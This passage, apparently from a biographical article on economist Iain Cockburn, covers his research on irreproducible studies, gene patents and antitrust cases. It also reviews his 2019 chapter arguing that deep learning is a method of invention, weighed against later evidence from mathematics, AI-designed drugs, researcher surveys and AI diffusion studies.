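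Even if the rate is right, $28 billion is the amount spent on irreproducible studies, not the amount wasted. A study whose main result does not hold up may still train a student, produce a useful technique or show others which approach to avoid. If such studies kept an average of 30% of their value, a figure chosen only for illustration, the loss would be just under $20 billion. But the calculation also leaves out what other laboratories and drug companies spend following up a false result, which could exceed the cost of the original study. The figure is best read as a rough indication of how much money is at stake.

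### Gene patents and research tools

Repeating an experiment may require the original cells, genes or data, which someone may own. While companies and universities were patenting genes, Cockburn wrote several essays on this problem, including *O Brave New Industry That Has Such Patents In It!* (2004), *State Street Meets the Human Genome Project* (2005) and *Blurred Boundaries* (2006). The 2007 essay on productivity draws on *Blurred Boundaries* and summarizes the argument.

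Publicly funded scientists mostly choose their own questions and publish the answers, a system known as open science. They study many subjects that no company would fund, and some of that work later becomes the basis for new drugs. When a university patents a research tool (a technique, material, instrument or data set used to make further discoveries), other scientists may have to pay for it or do without. They may then avoid the subject or be unable to check the original result. The discoveries lost this way would be hard to detect.

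There is also a case for such patents. By the 2000s drug companies depended on small biotechnology firms for many of their tools, and these firms relied on investors for funding. Cockburn warned that the industry would lose important research capacity if investors stopped funding them.

The evidence at the time showed little harm. One survey found that scientists in some fields had become less willing to share data. Fiona Murray and Scott Stern found that researchers cited a paper slightly less often after a patent was issued on the same discovery. Other surveys found few serious obstacles to obtaining tools, and academics who patented did not seem to do less basic research. Cockburn concluded that the threat to drug research was still hypothetical and that the full effects would take decades to appear. In the meantime he favoured open databases, research consortia and closer scrutiny of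 the terms on which universities license publicly funded discoveries. He later raised the same question about the data used to train AI.

### Government advice and court cases

Cockburn has also presented this research to government bodies. In 2004 he spoke to a US health department task force on importing drugs, and in 2009 he spoke at Federal Trade Commission (FTC) hearings on the market for intellectual property. In 2012 he spoke at a workshop held by the FTC and the Justice Department on the costs of patent assertion entities, which make money by enforcing patents instead of selling products.

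Boston University lists expert testimony by Cockburn in numerous lawsuits and arbitrations, on subjects that include patent damages, licensing agreements, antitrust and competition between brand-name and generic drugs. Parties to a case normally pay their experts, so this work belongs in his professional record alongside his research grants, but it is not in itself evidence that his research is biased.

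Cockburn also signed four briefs that groups of antitrust economists submitted to American courts between 2013 and 2016. The first was for the Supreme Court in *FTC v. Actavis*, a case about whether the maker of a brand-name drug may settle a patent dispute by paying generic companies to stay off the market for several years. In June 2013 the court ruled that such payments can break antitrust law and that judges should weigh each one on its facts. The other three briefs were for appeals over the drugs Lamictal, Effexor XR and Wellbutrin XL.

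## Artificial intelligence as a new method of invention, 2017–2026

In September 2017, Cockburn, Henderson and Stern presented a paper on how artificial intelligence (AI) might change research at an NBER conference in Toronto on the economics of AI. Most economic work on AI at the time dealt with automation and jobs. They argued that deep learning (machine learning with neural networks of many layers) could be a new method of invention. Griliches had said the same of hybrid corn, but that method helped only plant breeders, while deep learning might help researchers in almost any field. The paper became a book chapter in 2019.

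The three economists opened with the example of Atomwise, a start-up that trained neural networks to predict which molecules would have a useful biological effect. A drug company that could trust these predictions would need to test far fewer compounds in the laboratory. Atomwise reported much better results than conventional software, but the economists pointed out that no drug found with such methods had reached the market.

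The chapter explicitly builds on Griliches's work. It may also continue research by the same three on the slow spread of science-driven drug discovery in the 1990s. That link is an inference, because the chapter cites none of their papers on the drug industry.

### Two properties of a new technology

A general purpose technology is used in many sectors, keeps improving, and prompts further innovation in those sectors. The electric motor, for example, changed manufacturing, farming, shops and house building. Firms may invest too little in such technologies because of spillovers. If a hospital supplier finds a better way to read scans with AI, the underlying technology's developers can learn from it and improve their product for farmers and banks too. The supplier earns nothing from those gains, so it has less reason to do the work.

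Whether a technology is also a method of invention is a separate question. Lenses were useful in spectacles, but they mattered more in microscopes and telescopes, which let scientists study things nobody had seen before. Some methods of invention are useful only in a narrow range of fields. Genetically engineered mice, for example, transformed biomedical research but had no effect on aerospace.

Cockburn and colleagues used the two properties to sort four kinds of technology:

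| | Not a general purpose technology | General purpose technology |
|---|---|---|
| **Not a method of invention** | Industrial robots | Robots that sense and react, such as self-driving cars |
| **Method of invention** | Fixed algorithms, such as those that process brain scans | Deep learning |

An industrial robot repeats one task in a factory. A robot that reacts to its surroundings could work in many sectors, but it does not usually help anyone discover things. The algorithms behind functional brain scans gave neuroscientists a new way to do research, but they have little use elsewhere. Deep learning is a research method that can be used in many fields because the same procedure works on very different data. A neural network uses adjustable weights to turn inputs into a prediction, measures the prediction's error, and changes the weights to reduce it. The inputs can be molecules, X-rays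 or shopping records, as long as there are enough of them.

The table looks more definite than the argument behind it. The economists had so far seen little use of robots outside factories, so the top right cell was partly a forecast. They also called their discussion of deep learning up to that point "largely speculative".

A technology with both properties is especially hard to pay for. The maker of a research tool has to earn its money from later inventors, though nobody yet knows what they will invent. The tool may never be developed if property rights are weak, but strong rights may let its owner demand so much that later inventors give up. Cockburn had raised this concern about gene patents, but in 2007 he still considered the harm to drug research hypothetical. The 2019 chapter went further, arguing that attempts to patent gene fragments wholesale had caused long periods of uncertainty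 that lowered research productivity.

### Counting papers and patents

If deep learning was becoming a general purpose technology, papers on it should have spread beyond computer science. To check, Cockburn and colleagues searched a large publication database for AI keywords. They sorted 95,840 papers from 1990 to 2015 into learning systems, robotics, symbolic systems (programs that follow explicit logical rules) and a small general category. They also collected 13,615 US patents.

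The number of applied papers on learning systems (those published outside computer science journals) more than doubled in the seven years after 2009. By 2015 they made up almost half of all AI papers. Researchers outside the United States produced most of the early growth. The figure for the final year is partly an estimate because the data stopped in September.

The growth was less particular to learning systems than this suggests. These are the numbers of papers in five of the fields:

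| Field | Learning, 2004–06 | Learning, 2013–15 | Robotics, 2004–06 | Robotics, 2013–15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuroscience | 271 | 970 | 31 | 139 |
| Medicine | 231 | 516 | 69 | 83 |
| Chemistry | 325 | 490 | 24 | 92 |
| Materials science | 209 | 429 | 36 | 225 |
| Mathematics | 417 | 414 | 45 | 80 |

In materials science, robotics papers grew 525% and learning papers 105%. Across the ten fields the chapter lists besides computer science and telecommunications, robotics papers grew 144% and learning papers 79%. Robotics started from a very small base, though, and learning added about four times as many papers (2,076 against 508). The case for learning systems therefore depends on the number of papers, since robotics grew at a faster rate.

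The sorting was also crude. The economists counted computer vision as robotics and natural language processing as symbolic systems. But their leading example of progress in deep learning was an image-recognition contest, so some of the growth in "robotics" was probably deep learning. They also dropped papers that fell into more than one category, which could exclude work on deep learning for computer vision. The learning category could also include unrelated papers, because its keywords included "decision-making", a term that covers plenty of research without neural networks.

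The patents supported the thesis less strongly. Robotics accounted for 40% of them and learning systems for 28%, although learning patents had begun to rise faster near the end of the period. Patents take years to issue, so the weaker support may only reflect that delay.

Even a perfect count of papers would measure where researchers used AI but not whether it helped them discover more. If a chemist replaces an older statistical method with a neural network, the resulting paper adds to the count even if the network works no better.

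In a comment printed with the chapter, the University of Toronto economist Matthew Mitchell questioned whether AI was a technology for innovation and suggested it might instead be a very efficient way to imitate. Machine learning finds out what already works and exploits it, as when a news aggregator matches readers to stories that other companies paid to report. If AI makes innovation cheaper, inventors usually need less protection from patents and copyright because they have smaller costs to recover, but if it makes copying cheaper, they need more. Mitchell thought AI could do both, as plastic moulds had. The counts of papers cannot settle the question because they do not distinguish new ideas from copies.

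### Evidence since the chapter

Economists still take the thesis seriously. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*, found "suggestive evidence" that generative AI is both a general purpose technology and a method of invention. Scientists account for a far larger share of the use of Claude, an AI system, than of the workforce. Since 2023, about 60 public companies a quarter have mentioned AI on their conference calls in connection with research.

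This too is evidence of use, which is itself hard to measure. Baily and colleagues cite a US Census Bureau survey in which 17% of firms used AI in March 2026 and a McKinsey survey in which 88% did. The results probably differ because McKinsey's sample contains many more large corporations. Baily and colleagues also warn that earlier machine learning already contributes to productivity growth, so generative AI may have to match that contribution just to keep growth at its recent rate.

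Studies of scientists' output come closer to measuring research productivity. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) summarises work by Hao and colleagues on papers in the natural sciences from 1980 to 2025. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, but the range of topics studied shrank by 4.63%. The gap in output is too large to credit to AI alone, since productive scientists may also be quicker to adopt new tools. Research on companies has the same problem. According to *AI Innovation and Firm Performance in the Medical Device Industry* (2026), a French study found that firms with AI were more productive mainly because productive firms adopted it, except in the case of firms that developed their own AI.

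*Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) reports a similar result for more than a million scientific papers. AI was most strongly associated with impact and creativity where researchers had adapted it to their own questions. A general method may therefore still need local adaptation before it becomes useful, as hybrid corn did.

The strongest evidence for the thesis now comes from mathematics, where the number of learning papers had not grown by 2015. *Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) lists results from a few months of 2026. In May, a language model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points. An AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, followed in September, and OpenAI released more than 700 solutions to other open problems in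 October. These are discoveries rather than signs of tool use, and they are difficult to describe as imitation. But mathematicians can check a proof without running an experiment, which most sciences still require.

### AI-designed drugs in trials

Drug discovery, the chapter's opening case, has moved more slowly. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026), last checked on 18 November, lists no AI-discovered drug with full FDA approval.

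The closest to approval is zasocitinib, a pill for psoriasis. Campbell (2026), in *EADV 2026*, reported that it completely cleared the skin of 36.5% of patients after 16 weeks in a phase 3 trial, compared with 13.9% for a rival pill. The FDA should decide in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026). The drug is an awkward test of the thesis that AI is a new method of invention. Its discoverer, Nimbus, combined machine learning with physics-based simulation, and people disagree about whether it counts as an AI drug.

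Rentosertib, a drug for a disease that scars the lungs, is a clearer case because AI both picked the biological target and designed the molecule. In a phase 2a trial, patients on the highest dose gained an average of 98.4 mL of lung capacity, while those on a placebo lost 20.3 mL. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence with Emerging Pharmaceutical Technologies* reports that a phase 3 trial has begun. Other candidates have done badly. *AI in Drug Discovery* describes weak results for a Recursion drug and a programme that Exscientia stopped after seeing a competitor's data.

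Success rates across many compounds are more informative than results for single drugs. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites an analysis of 75 AI-discovered molecules that had entered trials since 2015. Almost 90% of those that finished phase 1 succeeded, compared with 40–65% historically. In phase 2 the rate was about 40%, the same as for other drugs.

If those figures hold, AI has already raised the chance that a compound entering human trials gets through both phases from 16–26%, at the historical rates, to about 36% (0.9 × 0.4). However, most of the molecules were still in trials when the analysis ended in 2023, and they were not a random sample. Many also targeted well-understood biology, where safety problems are less likely.

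*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* gives a plausible explanation for the difference between the phases. AI seems to be good at designing molecules that are safe and behave well in the body, which is most of what phase 1 requires. Success in phase 2 also depends on choosing the right target, which requires understanding the disease. This evidence suggests that AI has improved the search for compounds more than the choice of targets.

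### Research jobs and scientific understanding

The chapter also contained several warnings. One was that companies would replace research workers with capital. Much research is a search through many possibilities, and each test takes skilled labour. A model costs a lot to build but very little to use again. With F as the cost of building it, m as the cost of one prediction and c as the cost of one laboratory test, the model is cheaper once the number of candidates exceeds

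n = F / (c − m)

For instance, if a model costs $2 million, each prediction 10 cents and each test $50 (all invented figures), using the model is cheaper than testing every compound when there are more than about 40,000. The company would still have to test the most promising ones.

Cockburn and colleagues thought AI might "break science" in some fields. Scientists train for many years because they expect a career. If AI takes over the junior work, fewer people may start training, and the field could later run short of deep expertise.

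Brandenberger and her co-authors, all at MIT, surveyed 268 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers in mathematics in September and early October 2026. Of those who answered the question, 69.9% said they had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics over the previous couple of months. One respondent feared that a university would rather buy a professor $2,000 of AI use than pay a postdoc $40,000 a year. Another asked senior mathematicians to keep giving students small problems even when AI could solve them, because students learn from them.

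Brandenberger and colleagues say that their survey is not rigorous data collection. They recruited through department mailing lists and word of mouth, so worried people may have been more likely to reply. The question about staying measured intentions and did not ask for a reason, and nobody yet knows how many will leave. Almost everyone answered before OpenAI released its 700 solutions, so the figure may already be out of date. The survey shows that the chapter's concern was realistic, but not that AI has broken any career ladder yet.

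The economists also warned about prediction without understanding. A neural network can predict well without providing an explanation, and science often advances because someone sees what a result means. They imagined a network that works out the double helix from X-ray data at almost no cost. Noticing that the structure explains heredity would probably still take a person with a broad knowledge of biology.

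The phase 2 results fit this warning fairly well. Mathematics fits it less neatly, because a proof sets out its reasoning and other people can study it, though they have too little time to absorb the proofs. The survey asked young mathematicians whether they would still want the career if their main creative work became "proof digestion", turning a valid proof into something the community understands. Baily and colleagues regard the general question as open. Some researchers have evidence that generative AI builds an internal model of how things work, and others think it relies on rules of thumb.

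### Who controls the data

Cockburn and colleagues expected the basic algorithms of deep learning to stay public while companies kept their data private. A company that enters a market early collects data from its customers, uses it to improve its predictions, and so attracts more customers. Rivals with equally good algorithms would be unable to catch up. Companies would therefore race to collect data and refuse to share it, which would slow research that needs data from several sources. They recommended policies to encourage data sharing. They had no example of a company that had already won such a race, and noted that more than twenty firms were doing serious research on self-driving cars with no clear leader.

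Researchers have become concerned about private control of more than just data. Open data sets would not solve unequal access to computing power, which was one of the worries most widely shared by mathematicians in the 2026 survey, whatever they thought of AI in general. Of those who used a paid AI subscription, 62% paid at least partly out of their own pocket. One respondent feared that jobs would go to those who could afford the best models.

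### Distance from AI research

Cockburn has published little on AI since the chapter. His curriculum vitae to December 2023 includes no other publication on AI, and none on AI safety. Boston University lists the effect of AI on the innovation economy as one of his current projects.

His main later study is about how AI spreads from place to place. He first presented it in 2021 with James Bessen of Boston University and Jennifer Hunt of Rutgers University. *Is Distance from Innovation a Barrier to the Adoption of Artificial Intelligence?* (Hunt, Cockburn and Bessen, 2024) identifies the American hotspots of AI research before 2007 and uses online job advertisements from 2007 to 2019 to track where employers began to ask for AI skills.

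The share of job advertisements that asked for AI skills grew 17% more slowly in an area 200 km farther from the nearest hotspot. State borders between an area and its hotspot accounted for a fifth of the effect. Hunt and colleagues suggest that people may be less willing to move across a state border, and that some knowledge spreads only when people move. Similarly, drug companies had told Cockburn, Henderson and Stern in the 1990s that laboratories near a university found it easier to keep up with academic science.

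In the 2024 version, distance from places that produced AI papers mattered, but distance from places that produced patents did not. An earlier abstract by Bessen, Cockburn and Hunt had suggested the opposite, that distance was a greater barrier where a hotspot had more patents relative to papers. The evidence that distance matters is therefore stronger than the evidence for why it does.

The study also uses job advertisements as a stand-in for AI adoption. ITIF (2026), a technology policy institute, notes in a commentary that this assumes firms with more advertisements for AI jobs also use more AI. But a company can use AI bought from a supplier without hiring specialists. The earlier abstract reported no convincing effect of distance on AI adoption, perhaps because there was so little of it yet. The data end three years before ChatGPT made AI available to anyone with a web browser, so distance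 may matter less now for using AI than it did for developing it.
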